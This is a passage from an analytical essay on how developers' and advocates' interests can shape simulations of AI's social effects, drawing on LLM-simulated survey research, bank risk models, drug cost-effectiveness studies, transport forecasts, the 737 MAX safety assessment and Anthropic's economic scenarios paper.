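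This was hard to see in the agents' individual behaviour, and someone reading a few of the simulated posts would probably have missed it. GPT-5.2's agents chose the same type of action under both formats 99.7% of the time, but directed it at the same person only 55% of the time. Prose also affected the two models in opposite directions, making GPT-5.2's agents engage more with the other camp and DeepSeek V4 Flash's agents engage less.

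The two papers also differ on which settings matter. In May, showing GPT-5.2's agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chamber, while making more agents active in each round had no significant effect. In October, making more agents active strengthened it, and the longer feed had no significant effect. The papers used different statistical tests, but this can't explain why the longer feed's effect on assortativity fell from 0.030 to 0.001. The same researchers, using the same model and nominally the same settings, got a different list of sensitive choices within five months, so a company can't safely rely on anyone's earlier list, including its own.

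These experiments are limited to two set-ups and a few models, some of them small. The agents' stances never changed, so the network experiment measured who talks to whom, not whether anyone was persuaded. DeepSeek's stable results in the Prisoner's Dilemma are no evidence that it plays like a person, because a model that ignored its persona would be just as stable. Ye and colleagues also distinguish robustness from accuracy, and the audit card they propose for reporting such checks covers only robustness.

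### Where simulated respondents do well

There is also good evidence for simulated respondents. In the most impressive study that Cummins reviews, Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants of 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples. Such experiments usually show different groups different messages and compare their answers. Across 476 effects, the simulated and real results correlated at 0.85, and the simulation predicted the real results at least as well on average as human forecasters did. Other researchers found that models' moral judgements correlated with people's at above 0.90, and that models behaved close to the human average in six classic economic games.

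Careful set-up can also bring simulated answers closer to real ones. Cao and colleagues, for example, did this by training models on the distribution of answers in international surveys.

A company that wanted to know which of five messages is most persuasive in a single reading could reasonably start with a simulation. Its actual question is harder to answer, partly because correlation ignores scale. If a simulation exaggerated every effect by half, its correlation with the real effects would be unchanged. In the spread model, that exaggeration turns a persuasion rate of 2% into 3%, which is enough to reverse the company's decision. Hewitt and colleagues found that the simulated effects were too large and needed scaling down, which is easy to do when the real effects are known.

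Simulated people are also too predictable. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of a real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with the participants' own. The real answers varied along nearly ten independent dimensions and the simulated ones along about five, as if the model applied a simple rule to a few facts about each person. The paper rejects using such respondents as stand-ins for individuals.

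A fair reply is that a forecast of national opinion needn't get individuals right. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues for judging synthetic data by its intended use, and describes a benchmark that scores 15 models on population-wide statistics for a similar reason. This reply holds for a simple opinion poll but is weaker for a rumour, because a rumour's spread can depend on unusual people. In the spread model, a well-connected tenth of the population was enough to sustain a belief that would otherwise have died out.

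A simulation with accurate averages can also be wrong about how people react to a change, which is what the company is asking about. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of synthetic respondents, cites a study in which simulated samples matched human averages but not marginal effects (how much answers change when one factor changes). Schröder and colleagues, whom Cummins also discusses, reworded moral scenarios so that they looked similar but meant something different. People changed their judgements, but the models gave nearly the same ratings as before.

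A survey doesn't test how errors spread between agents, however many of its answers are accurate, because each error affects only one answer. In a simulated society, one agent's mistaken reply becomes part of what the next agent reads.

### Two ways to bring in human data

In *This Human Study Did Not Involve Human Subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) compare two strategies for making simulated participants trustworthy. In the *heuristic* strategy, researchers improve the simulation through better prompts or further training until its answers look enough like human ones, then use it in place of people. They consider this useful for exploring ideas but note that it provides no statistical guarantee. In their alternative, *statistical calibration*, researchers keep some human participants in every study and use their answers to correct the simulated results.

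To see how the correction works, suppose 10,000 simulated adults talk to the chatbot about a policy and 30% change their view. The company also recruits 500 real people for the same conversation and simulates those 500. If 20% of the real people and 28% of their simulated counterparts change their view, the simulation is 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 30 − 8 = 22%.

Suppose the team had formatted the personas differently and got 40% in the large simulation and 38% for the simulated counterparts. The simulation would be 18 points too high, so the corrected estimate would again be 22%. With real data the correction wouldn't be this exact, but the errors balance out on average if the 500 are a random sample of the population and the team fixes the configuration before it sees their answers. A bad configuration then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, so the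 team has little to gain from trying configurations until one gives the result it wants.

The gain over just asking 500 people may be small, though. It depends on how well simulated answers correlate with the same people's real answers. At a correlation of 0.4, the highest that Cummins found for ranking people, even the best possible weighting reduces the variance of the estimate by 0.4², or 16%. The estimate would then be as precise as one from about 595 people without simulation.

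Calibration needs human data on the outcome being forecast, which is a more serious obstacle for the chatbot company. Data from five hundred volunteers can correct an estimate of what one conversation does, but not of what a year of conversations does to a country. For that part of the forecast, the team can use only the heuristic strategy and has to argue that its simulated society looks realistic enough.

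### When the developer's own model plays the public

An AI company's own language model is an obvious candidate for the simulated public, because the company can run many copies cheaply and its engineers know the model well. But the same model, or a close relative, would then play both the chatbot and the citizens it persuades. The Prisoner's Dilemma results show that a model can behave very differently against a copy of itself than against another kind of opponent.

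Developers also train their models to be helpful and agreeable, which may affect how the models play ordinary citizens, though it isn't clear in which direction. Agreeable citizens might give in to any polite argument and make the chatbot look dangerous, but a model that has learned to reject false claims might produce a population that dismisses the rumour about postal votes, making the chatbot look safe. Direct evidence on either effect is thin. The clearest sign that trained behaviour can distort a simulated public is in Cummins's second study, where some configurations failed because the models refused to predict a person's gender, age or race.

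The company has more choices of model than an outside researcher would. It may have versions from before safety training, and it can train a version to imitate survey respondents. Either could well be more realistic than the public product. But each also gives the company another free choice, and outsiders may not have access to the version used.

The model that simulates the citizens can also change between runs. If the company simulates its chatbot in January, adds a safeguard, updates its models and simulates again in March, a drop in the number of persuaded citizens could come from the safeguard or from the updated model simulating the citizens. Once the company retires the January version, outsiders can no longer re-run the first simulation.

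The developer can avoid this problem more easily than anyone else, because it can keep an exact copy of its own model and use it for both runs. It could also repeat the simulation with competitors' models as the public, which would cost little compared with training a chatbot. Agreement between the models would be mildly reassuring, though models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. If they disagreed as much as GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek did over a bullet list, the company would know that its estimate depended on which model it had used.

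## How an interest in the answer shapes the model

A company whose estimate varies widely between configurations still has to publish something. The people who choose the configuration usually know which answer would suit their employer, and they see results while they are still choosing. This can bias the published estimate toward that answer, whereas a random choice would be as likely to alarm people unduly as to reassure them unduly.

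### How results drift without fraud

In the example of the rumour about postal votes, the 10% limit still applies. Everyone on the team running the simulation would like the release to go ahead, but nobody would make up a number.

A team that investigates only unwelcome results biases its estimate, even though every correction is a real improvement. Suppose the right answer is 12%, and a mistake in the code is equally likely to push the first run to 16% or 8%. If the run gives 16%, that looks high, so someone spends a week going through the code, finds the mistake and corrects the result to 12%. Half of all such teams would instead get 8%, leave the mistake in place, and release a chatbot that breaks their own rule.

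Tuning also lets an interest in the answer affect the result, because a simulation needs adjusting before it behaves sensibly and there is no natural point at which to stop. The team changes how long believers keep talking, then how many posts people see, and stops when the curve looks realistic and the total is 9%. One more sensible adjustment might have returned the total to 13%, but the team is satisfied with 9% and doesn't try one.

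By now the team has made a dozen versions of the model, and all but the last exceeded the limit. The team's report describes only the last one, because the others seem like drafts that few readers would want to see, so readers never learn about the earlier results.

Some of the bias can enter before any run, when someone chooses a scenario that leaves out the bad case. Nobody then has to search for a reassuring configuration. A manager who defines the project as "effects in the first six months, under normal conditions" has already excluded elections and slow growth. In the spread model, a six-month limit was enough to reduce the result from an eventual 31% to less than 1%.

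The manager also decides who builds the model. Suppose one candidate has long argued that chatbots hardly change anyone's mind, and another that they change minds easily. Both are sincere, and each would use the same parameters no matter who was paying. If the company hires the first, its interest has shaped the result without distorting anyone's judgement, and an inquiry into the modeller's conduct would find nothing wrong.

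### The arithmetic of searching

Assume that the chatbot is in fact dangerous, and that any one defensible configuration has a 10% chance of making it look safe. A team that tries n independent configurations gets at least one "safe" result with probability

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

This probability is 10% for one try, passes 50% at the seventh, and reaches 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, at 20. Twenty tries cover less than 1% of the 2,187 configurations available for the simulated town.

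Real configurations aren't independent, because they share data, code and often the language model. This lowers the chance that at least one of the 20 shows "safe" below 88%. If all 20 always agreed, the chance would stay at 10%. Suppose instead that all 20 rely on the same survey, and that one such survey in five is misleading. Each configuration has an independent 50% chance of showing "safe" if the survey is misleading, and no chance if it is sound. Each is still wrong 10% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the 20 shows "safe" is now only about 20%. When that happens, though, around ten configurations show "safe" together, and the team can truthfully report that many versions of its model agree.

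The same thing happens when a team picks the most convenient number from a range. If defensible estimates of the rumour's reach are normally distributed around 14% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest of 20 independent estimates averages about 8.4%, well under the limit. The highest averages about 19.6%, which would suit a group campaigning for a ban. If the estimates have a pairwise correlation of 0.75, the lowest averages about 11.2%.

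None of this proves that anyone searches. To measure the effect of an interest, researchers need a field where the interested party runs the model and someone can check the answer later, or at least compare it with one from a party that has less at stake.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

The closest parallel is in banking. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Before 2007 the requirement was roughly the same for every company loan. New international rules, Basel II, then let large banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default within a year. A bank needs less capital when its estimate is lower.

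Colliard (2015) points out that banks also show these figures to investors, and that such outside uses may affect which model they choose. A model's inaccuracy alone is weak evidence of such an effect. Colliard recalls that in August 2007 Goldman Sachs went through several events that, according to its internal models, should happen once in 10¹³⁵ years, but a model can be that wrong without anyone wanting it to be.

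*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012 to isolate the effect of the incentive. Of 1,603 banks, 45 had chosen to use their own models. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined its capital for some loans but not for others, and it reported both sets of estimates. Many firms also had loans of both kinds. All lenders should arrive at about the same estimate for a firm, because loan contracts usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all.

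Estimates for the same firm in the same year were 22 to 29% lower where they determined required capital. Raising the median estimate of 0.38% by that much would increase required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%. The estimates look worse when compared with what later happened to the borrowers.

| Loans where the estimate set capital, by reported risk | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported risk | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, from reported risk | The same, from actual defaults |
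|---|---|---|---|
| Safest quarter | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| Second quarter | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| Third quarter | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Riskiest quarter | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

For the safest quarter of loans, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. Behn and colleagues estimate that banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital across all these loans, or 76% more, if the requirements had been based on actual default rates.

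Plain optimism explains this poorly. A banker who thinks too well of customers should do so for all of them, but the estimates that had no effect on capital didn't have the same downward bias. Better private information fares no better, since a bank that reported less risk because it knew more should have suffered fewer losses. Losses on these loans were similar or higher. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that they recognised a risk they weren't reporting. (Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.)

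The gap was also larger for banks with a stronger incentive to underreport. For the same firm in the same year, banks short of capital reported lower risk than well-capitalised ones, and banks that depended on lending reported lower risk than banks with other income. The largest banks underreported less, but this neither supports nor undermines the argument, because size could have either increased or reduced underreporting.

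Selection is harder to dismiss. If several banks compete for a new customer, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win the loan, so honest errors would accumulate in the loans that banks make. This fits rather well with the finding that the problem lay in new loans. Banks didn't lower their estimates for existing customers when the new rules took effect for a portfolio, but in 2009 they underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues concede that some such selection may have occurred, but they think the interest rates show that banks knew their estimates were too low. They suggest that loan officers could have left out an unfavourable impression of a firm's management, which is hard for outsiders to verify, and that a new loan has no earlier estimate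 to reveal the omission.

They stress that their paper is not about outright fraud. Supervisors had approved all of these models. But the supervisors examined each model separately and could not see the interest rates, so they could not make the comparison that revealed the pattern.

American data allow a still closer comparison, because several banks often own shares of the same large loan. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) collected 15 banks' risk estimates for nearly 15,000 such loans between 2010 and 2013, and compared each estimate with the median for that loan in that quarter. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's 69% above. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. Over a whole portfolio, this gap between weakly and strongly capitalised banks could reach one percentage point.

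Plosser and Santos tested several innocent explanations. Incompetence should produce scattered errors instead of a lean in one direction. A relaxed attitude to risk should be a stable trait, but the link with capital also appeared within individual banks over time. Weak banks might have bought only the loans they liked, so the researchers controlled for how selective each bank was. The link was even stronger among banks that had arranged a new loan themselves and so had other reasons to take part. Weak banks might also have had private information, but their estimates explained the prices of their own loans less well than other banks' estimates did. The study can't show who was right, because it compares banks' estimates with each other and not with later defaults.

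Both papers make an argument that deserves less weight than their others. It relies on the formula that turns estimates into capital requirements, which is steepest for safe borrowers. Behn and colleagues found the most underreporting among the safest firms, and explain that a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital for those firms. Plosser and Santos found that scarce capital had a stronger effect on estimates for risky firms, and explain that a bank must reduce those estimates more to save the same amount. Each explanation is reasonable, but if the same incentive can explain either pattern, neither pattern is much evidence for it. The link with scarce capital is more convincing because it appears in both studies.

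In 2012 Britain's Financial Services Authority compared different banks' estimates for the same hypothetical portfolio and, as Plosser and Santos report, found differences between banks. Because the loans were identical, different customers can't explain the disagreement, though such a test doesn't show which bank is right. The later Basel III rules narrow banks' modelling choices and set an "output floor", which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Once a bank has reached the floor, a more optimistic estimate doesn't reduce the requirement further, so the regulator doesn't have to prove bias. Setting the floor requires a standard calculation, and no regulator has one for how many people a chatbot will persuade.

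### Drug companies and the choice of inputs

Like the chatbot company's model, many of the models that drug companies pay for have to extrapolate from short experiments to years of effects. In many countries, an insurer or public health system will consider covering a new drug only if its maker submits a cost-effectiveness analysis. The result is usually the extra cost per quality-adjusted life year gained (a year of life in full health).

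If a drug costs $30,000 more than the existing treatment and gives patients an extra half a year in full health, the additional cost is $60,000 per year of full health gained. If the modeller assumes the benefit lasts longer and totals three quarters of a year, this falls to $40,000. An insurer with a limit of $50,000 would refuse the drug in the first case and pay for it in the second.

*Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) examined 8,192 analyses published between 1976 and 2021. Companies wholly or partly funded 2,437 of them. After adjusting for the disease, the type of treatment and each analysis's methods, Xie and Zhou found that sponsored analyses had about twice the odds of reporting a figure under $50,000 and more than three times the odds of reporting one under $150,000. Among analyses of treatments that worked better and cost more, sponsored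 figures were 33% lower.

Companies could get lower figures honestly if their products were better, or if they commissioned analyses mainly for products they expected to do well. Adjusting for the type of disease can't rule out either explanation, because two cancer drugs can differ greatly in value. Xie and Zhou also couldn't check whether each analysis compared the new treatment with a sensible alternative.

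Some of the analyses in Xie and Zhou's data use costs and outcomes recorded for individual patients during a clinical trial, while most combine inputs from many sources in a model and project them years ahead. Sponsorship made no significant difference to the results of the trial-based analyses but a large difference to those of the model-based ones. If sponsors simply had better drugs, some of that advantage should appear in the trial-based analyses too. Xie and Zhou instead point to earlier work which found that sponsored studies tended to use inputs that favoured the company's product. This doesn't prove that the choice of inputs caused the difference, since a drug's real advantage may emerge only after a trial ends, but the difference does appear where modellers have the most freedom.

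The gap remained among the better-documented analyses. The registry that supplied the analyses scores each one from 0 to 7 for its methods and reporting. The sponsorship effect was significant among studies that scored above 3, and sponsored analyses were more likely to score above 5, so a reader who judged the models by how professional they looked would have missed the effect.

Selective publication may add to the bias. About 70% of all published figures were below $50,000 and only about 20% were above $100,000. Xie and Zhou interpret this as a sign that unfavourable analyses go unpublished, especially when a company pays for them. But the pattern would be similar if researchers had mostly chosen to study good-value treatments.

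### Railways, roads and honest optimism

Governments can also have an interest in the answer. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2013; first published in 2005) covered 210 transport projects in 14 countries. It compared the traffic forecast available when the government decided to build each project with the actual count in the first year of operation.

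Nine in ten rail forecasts were too high. The average overestimate across the 27 rail projects was 65%, or 106% without two German outliers. At 106%, a line that planners expected to carry 100,000 passengers a day would typically have carried about half that.

Forecasts for the 183 road projects were also poor. Half of them were off by more than 20%, but some were too high and others too low, and on average they were 8.7% too low. Ordinary uncertainty can produce errors like these, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues consider the rail forecasts too consistently high for that. They point out that promoters of rail projects usually compete harder for funding, which gives them more reason to exaggerate. Rail forecasts also didn't improve over the 30 years of the study, although better techniques should have helped anyone trying to be accurate.

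The researchers also collected explanations for 234 projects, mostly the same ones. For rail, "deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common explanation. The explanations came partly from project managers and partly from other researchers, and for some projects the data don't show which, so this result isn't necessarily a confession. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that what people say about their reasons is often unreliable. They still conclude that the overestimates indicate intent, which the study's design can't establish.

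Optimism is one reason to doubt that a skewed forecast was meant to mislead. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg lists optimism and strategic misrepresentation as the two standing problems of conventional forecasting. The 2005 study retells a story by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once helped to write a school curriculum in Israel. His team members privately wrote down estimates of 18 to 30 months, with no intention of misleading a funder. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

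The study also covers only completed projects. Suppose ten cities each plan a line that would carry 50,000 passengers a day, their honest forecasters miss by up to 30% in either direction, and the government funds the three lines with the highest forecasts. All three will probably carry fewer passengers than forecast, even though no forecaster inflated the numbers. The contrast with roads doesn't settle whether forecasters were biased, because stronger competition for money increases both this selection effect and the temptation to inflate forecasts.

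Even errors that consistently fall in one direction can have an innocent explanation. After the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, traffic in Denmark fell for the first time in decades, and Danish forecasters adjusted their models to match. Traffic then grew rapidly. Over about ten years, the average error of Danish road forecasts rose from 3% to 55%, nearly all of it from underestimating traffic. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute this to an assumption that forecasters kept using after conditions had changed. A team that calibrates a model of persuasion on how people reacted to the first chatbots could make the same mistake without any interest in the answer.

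### The pilot in Boeing's safety assessment

Safety engineers also have to estimate, or at least assume, how people will behave. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. A false reading from one sensor could activate it. Boeing therefore had to judge how dangerous an unintended activation would be, which depended on how the pilots would react.

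The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed that judgement in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019). According to the report, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would act immediately to relieve the pressure on the controls, and would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. On this basis Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined which safety requirements the system had to meet.

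Boeing put pilots in a simulator, but the exercise was easier than the real emergency. Its engineers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it, without simulating the failed sensor that would cause this. In flight, the sensor's false reading also set the captain's control column shaking and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in the simulator had none of these distractions. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause.

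A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a sensor failed and the pilots faced several alarms at once. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. The crew of the previous flight countered several nose-down movements before cutting off the automatic trim and landing safely. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes.

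The NTSB's evidence doesn't establish that this was a motivated choice. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its aircraft models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator. The NTSB criticised that guidance, which allowed such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for several alarms at once. Boeing had always used these assumptions, with its regulator's approval, so they can't have been a response to an awkward result on one aircraft. If Boeing's interest had an influence anywhere, it was more likely in the design of the simulator test, which left out the harder scenario, though that is a guess about motive.

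The case is better evidence of how an untested behavioural parameter can undermine an assessment. Even if the equations for the stabilizer were entirely correct, the assessment would still fail, because the real pilots faced several problems rather than the single one assumed.

### What AI companies and advocates stand to gain

Nobody appears to have measured a sponsorship effect in simulations of AI's impact on society. Claims about how developers' and campaigners' interests shape these simulations are therefore inferences from their incentives and from other fields.

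A developer that wants to release a product benefits from a low estimate of harm, which can spare it a delay, expensive safeguards or a fight with a regulator. The closest parallel is a bank with little capital, which has an incentive to underestimate its risk. By that comparison, the temptation to underestimate harm should be strongest when a company is short of money or behind a competitor and its estimate is just over the limit.

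But developers also have customers and investors, who want to hear that the technology is powerful. A company selling the chatbot to political campaigns would want a model built on the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured right after a conversation. When the same company asks a regulator for permission to release it, the company would prefer the much smaller effect that remained months later. Each figure is accurate for the time it was measured. Likewise, in the earlier office-worker example, a salesperson can talk about six million jobs' worth of work that employers could automate, while a lobbyist can tell ministers that only two million people would end up without a job.

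Alarming results can be useful to a developer in subtler ways. A company that sells a safeguard looks best if its simulation shows great harm without the safeguard and hardly any with it. An established company might welcome frightening results if they lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Within a company, the safety team may need a worrying number to get staff and computing time, while the product team needs a reassuring one. The company's overall interest is therefore too crude a guide to which way a particular simulation will lean. It is more useful to ask who commissioned the simulation, for which audience, and what that audience would do with the answer.

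Advocates who want stricter rules gain from alarm, because it brings press coverage, donations and the attention of legislators. They can search for parameters that produce the result they want as easily as a company can, and the same arithmetic applies. Being sincere doesn't prevent this bias and may make it worse, since people who believe that a disaster is coming will naturally suspect a bug in a model that shows none. Groups that campaign for faster adoption of AI have the opposite interest. Academics have a milder version of the problem, because a striking result in either direction is easier to publish than a dull one.

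Developers and campaign groups also have reasons to predict accurately. A developer that releases a harmful product may face lawsuits and lose customers, and a campaign group whose predictions keep failing loses its audience. These pressures work best when somebody can eventually compare the prediction with the outcome. A bank's estimate can be checked against the outcome within a year, yet German banks underreported risk throughout the period that Behn and colleagues studied. A forecast of national opinion may never be checked at all. However, a formula turned every reduction in a bank's estimate into a saving, whereas an AI developer gains from a lower estimate only if somebody acts on it. It would be rash to apply the 22 to 29% figure to AI, or the 33% from drug analyses.

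In the German study, the banks' interest rates reflected a risk that their reported estimates left out, apparently because the rates affected the banks' own income. This suggests checking an AI company's simulations against the forecasts on which it stakes its own money, such as how many people will use a product and for how long. If the company orders computing power for forty million users in a country but simulates the social impact with five million, it should explain the difference.

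## Choices in simulations published by AI companies and advocates

Checking whether an interest has shaped a particular simulation of AI requires comparing the simulation's inputs with its claims. Evidence from banks, drug companies and railways can't settle that question. Publications from Anthropic and Emergence AI, as well as *AI 2027*, each contain enough detail for outsiders to try. They can show which choices were open and how far the results depended on them, but not why anyone made a choice.

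### Anthropic's economic scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models how AI could change the American economy by 2030. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, published the paper in September 2026 with an interactive web page, *What will our economic future look like?*, where readers can enter their own expectations.

The model treats the economy as a huge number of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or wiring a house, and works roughly as follows.

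1. It divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62.4% of workers, and AI affects only their tasks.
2. The modeller enters the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, and how often people actually use it for them. If AI can affect 30% of tasks and people use it 40% of the time, AI is involved in 12% of all work.
3. The modeller enters how much more productive AI makes that work.
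4. The modeller enters how much of it AI does alone instead of helping a worker, and how many new tasks for people appear for each one that AI takes over. Work that AI does alone moves from labour to capital, meaning machines and their owners.
5. The model then works out how many cognitive workers lose their jobs and how quickly they find others, mostly outside cognitive work. Those still searching are unemployed.

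Korinek and colleagues chose three sets of these inputs as their scenarios.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
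| Ease of changing occupation (0.17 is normal) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Share of missing jobs that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

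The same equations produce anything from a slight improvement to the largest economic upheaval on record. Korinek and colleagues chose the scenarios to match the range of published predictions. The modest scenario is close to an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, the substantial scenario is close to 2023 forecasts by banks and consultancies, and the extreme scenario is close to predictions from research on explosive growth.

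The productivity gain explains only part of the GDP growth. In the substantial scenario, AI raises the combined productivity of labour and capital by about 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%, where 0.6 is labour's share of income and 0.45 is the productivity gain in logarithms. Most of the remaining growth comes from extra capital, because work that moves to machines needs more machines. GDP therefore depends heavily on how much work AI does alone and how many new tasks appear. The paper's approximate formula for GDP, which ignores unemployment, gives about 9% for the substantial scenario. If only those two inputs change, the formula gives about 6% with their values from the modest scenario and about 12% with their values from the extreme scenario.

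### The inputs with the least behind them

Korinek and colleagues list every parameter and either cite a source for it or label it an assumption. Current data supports some of the parameters quite well. The US government's population survey provides the size of the two groups and the normal rate of job changes, while business surveys and records of Claude use provide the starting point for AI in 2026. The values for 2030 are necessarily assumptions.

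The inputs for how workers find new jobs are among the least supported by evidence. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can estimate them precisely, because AI hasn't yet displaced many workers. They start from past job changes when setting the ease of changing occupation, but the speed at which growing occupations advertise jobs is only an assumption. That speed is five times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Faster advertising gets displaced workers back into jobs sooner, so this choice lowers unemployment in the extreme scenario. Making it harder to change occupation raises unemployment.

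Two other uncertain inputs are the same in all three scenarios, and the paper varies each as a robustness check. One is how strongly the supply of capital responds to its return. The main results use a value of 3, meaning that the capital stock grows by 3% when its rental price rises by 1%. An earlier study supports 6 over the long run, but economies take decades to adjust that far. Historical saving rates would support less than 3 over five years, but investors around the world can finance data centres that take only a year or two to build.

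| Response of capital supply | Substantial: GDP | Substantial: average wage | Extreme: GDP | Extreme: average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3 (main results) | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6 | +9.1% | +3.7% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

Whether AI raises or lowers the average wage in these two scenarios depends on this number. The web page lists rising average wages across the three scenarios among its four findings, which is correct at a value of 3. At a value of 1, the average wage ends up lower than it would have been without AI, but this result appears only in the paper.

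Korinek and colleagues also describe a bleaker case. AI's abilities and use follow the substantial scenario, but AI does 90% of its work alone and creates no new tasks, workers struggle to change occupation, and the capital supply parameter is set to 1. GDP still rises by 7.2%, but keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take 84% of the gain. These parameter values are all within the ranges the paper considers, but the numbers for this case appear only in a footnote.

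The other robustness check varies how slowly cognitive wages adjust. People who keep their jobs rarely take pay cuts, which supports a value near 0.9, while people who change jobs often accept lower pay, which supports a value nearer 0. There is no agreed figure, and the main results use 0.5. In the extreme scenario, that value leaves 17.9% of cognitive workers unemployed and cognitive wages 11.5% below the no-AI path. At 0.9, unemployment rises to 24.0% and wages are 2.8% above the no-AI path. At 0, where wages are fully flexible, only 2.6% are unemployed but wages are 42.2% lower. A campaigner who wanted a high unemployment figure and a company that wanted a low one could both cite research on wages to support their choice, although cognitive workers do badly in every version.

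### A fixed number that rules out job growth

Neither check varies the *elasticity of substitution across tasks*, which is 0.5 in every scenario. It determines how much more of a task people want when the task gets cheaper. Suppose AI halves the time lawyers need to review a contract, and the price of a review also halves. At an elasticity of 0.5, demand rises by a factor of about 1.4, so lawyers who used to spend 100 hours on reviews now spend about 71. At 1.5, demand rises by a factor of about 2.8, and they spend about 141 hours.

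The choice of elasticity barely affects GDP. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 in the approximate formula increases the substantial scenario's gain only from about 9.0% to 9.4%. But it greatly affects cognitive jobs. In the model, automation removes some of these jobs, and new tasks can at most replace them. At any elasticity below 1, helping workers be more productive removes more jobs, so AI can't increase cognitive employment, whatever a reader enters for the other inputs.

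Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 because it is a standard value in this literature, and one related paper assumes an even lower one. But they also note that estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Some economists who reviewed a draft questioned whether the occupations most exposed to AI will shrink at all, and Anthropic lists this among the unresolved criticisms. The fall in cognitive employment is therefore partly an assumption of the model, although it looks like a result.

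### What the scenarios leave out

The model includes no advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. It also leaves out catastrophic risks, business cycles, financial crises, and the feedback in which people who lose their jobs spend less and cause further job losses. Displaced workers who find a job in the other group immediately earn that group's normal wage, although studies of real layoffs find lasting earnings losses.

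These last two omissions make the results look milder. Other choices make the results look more severe or growth look smaller. For example, the model leaves out most of AI's value to people at home, and research within the model doesn't lead to better AI, so it can't produce runaway growth. The team also chose starting productivity gains about a quarter the size of an estimate from Anthropic's own data on Claude conversations. These choices don't seem to lean consistently in one direction.

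### No probabilities, and a survey in their place

Korinek and colleagues stress that their scenarios aren't predictions and attach no probabilities to them. This is reasonable, since they have little basis for doing so, but readers still have to decide which scenario to take seriously. The closest thing to guidance is a survey of 10,980 American adults. The team converted respondents' expectations about AI into inputs for the model and found that the typical result was close to the "substantial" scenario.

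Part of this agreement comes from how the team used the survey. For instance, the survey didn't ask about new tasks or the speed of recruitment, so the team used the substantial scenario's values for both.

The question about AI's abilities mattered more. Respondents judged which of eight tasks, from routine emails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, AI would be able to do by 2030. The median answer was six, which the team converted to 71% of knowledge work. The survey also asked employed people how much of their own working time they spent on tasks that AI would be able to do by 2030. The median among people in cognitive occupations was 27%. Converted in the same way, this would mean AI could affect about 17% of the economy's tasks, less than in the modest scenario. With the other inputs at their median survey values, the approximate formula gives a GDP gain of about 4% using the answers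 about people's own work and about 11% using the answers about the eight tasks. The paper reports the 27% and notes that people often expect new technology to affect other people's work more than their own.

Summarizing the survey also involved a choice. The paper gives the median GDP gain as 8.6%, while the web page gives 10%. The 8.6% may be the median of the results from running the model separately on each person's answers, while the 10% may come from running it once on the median answers.

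### What the reviewers changed

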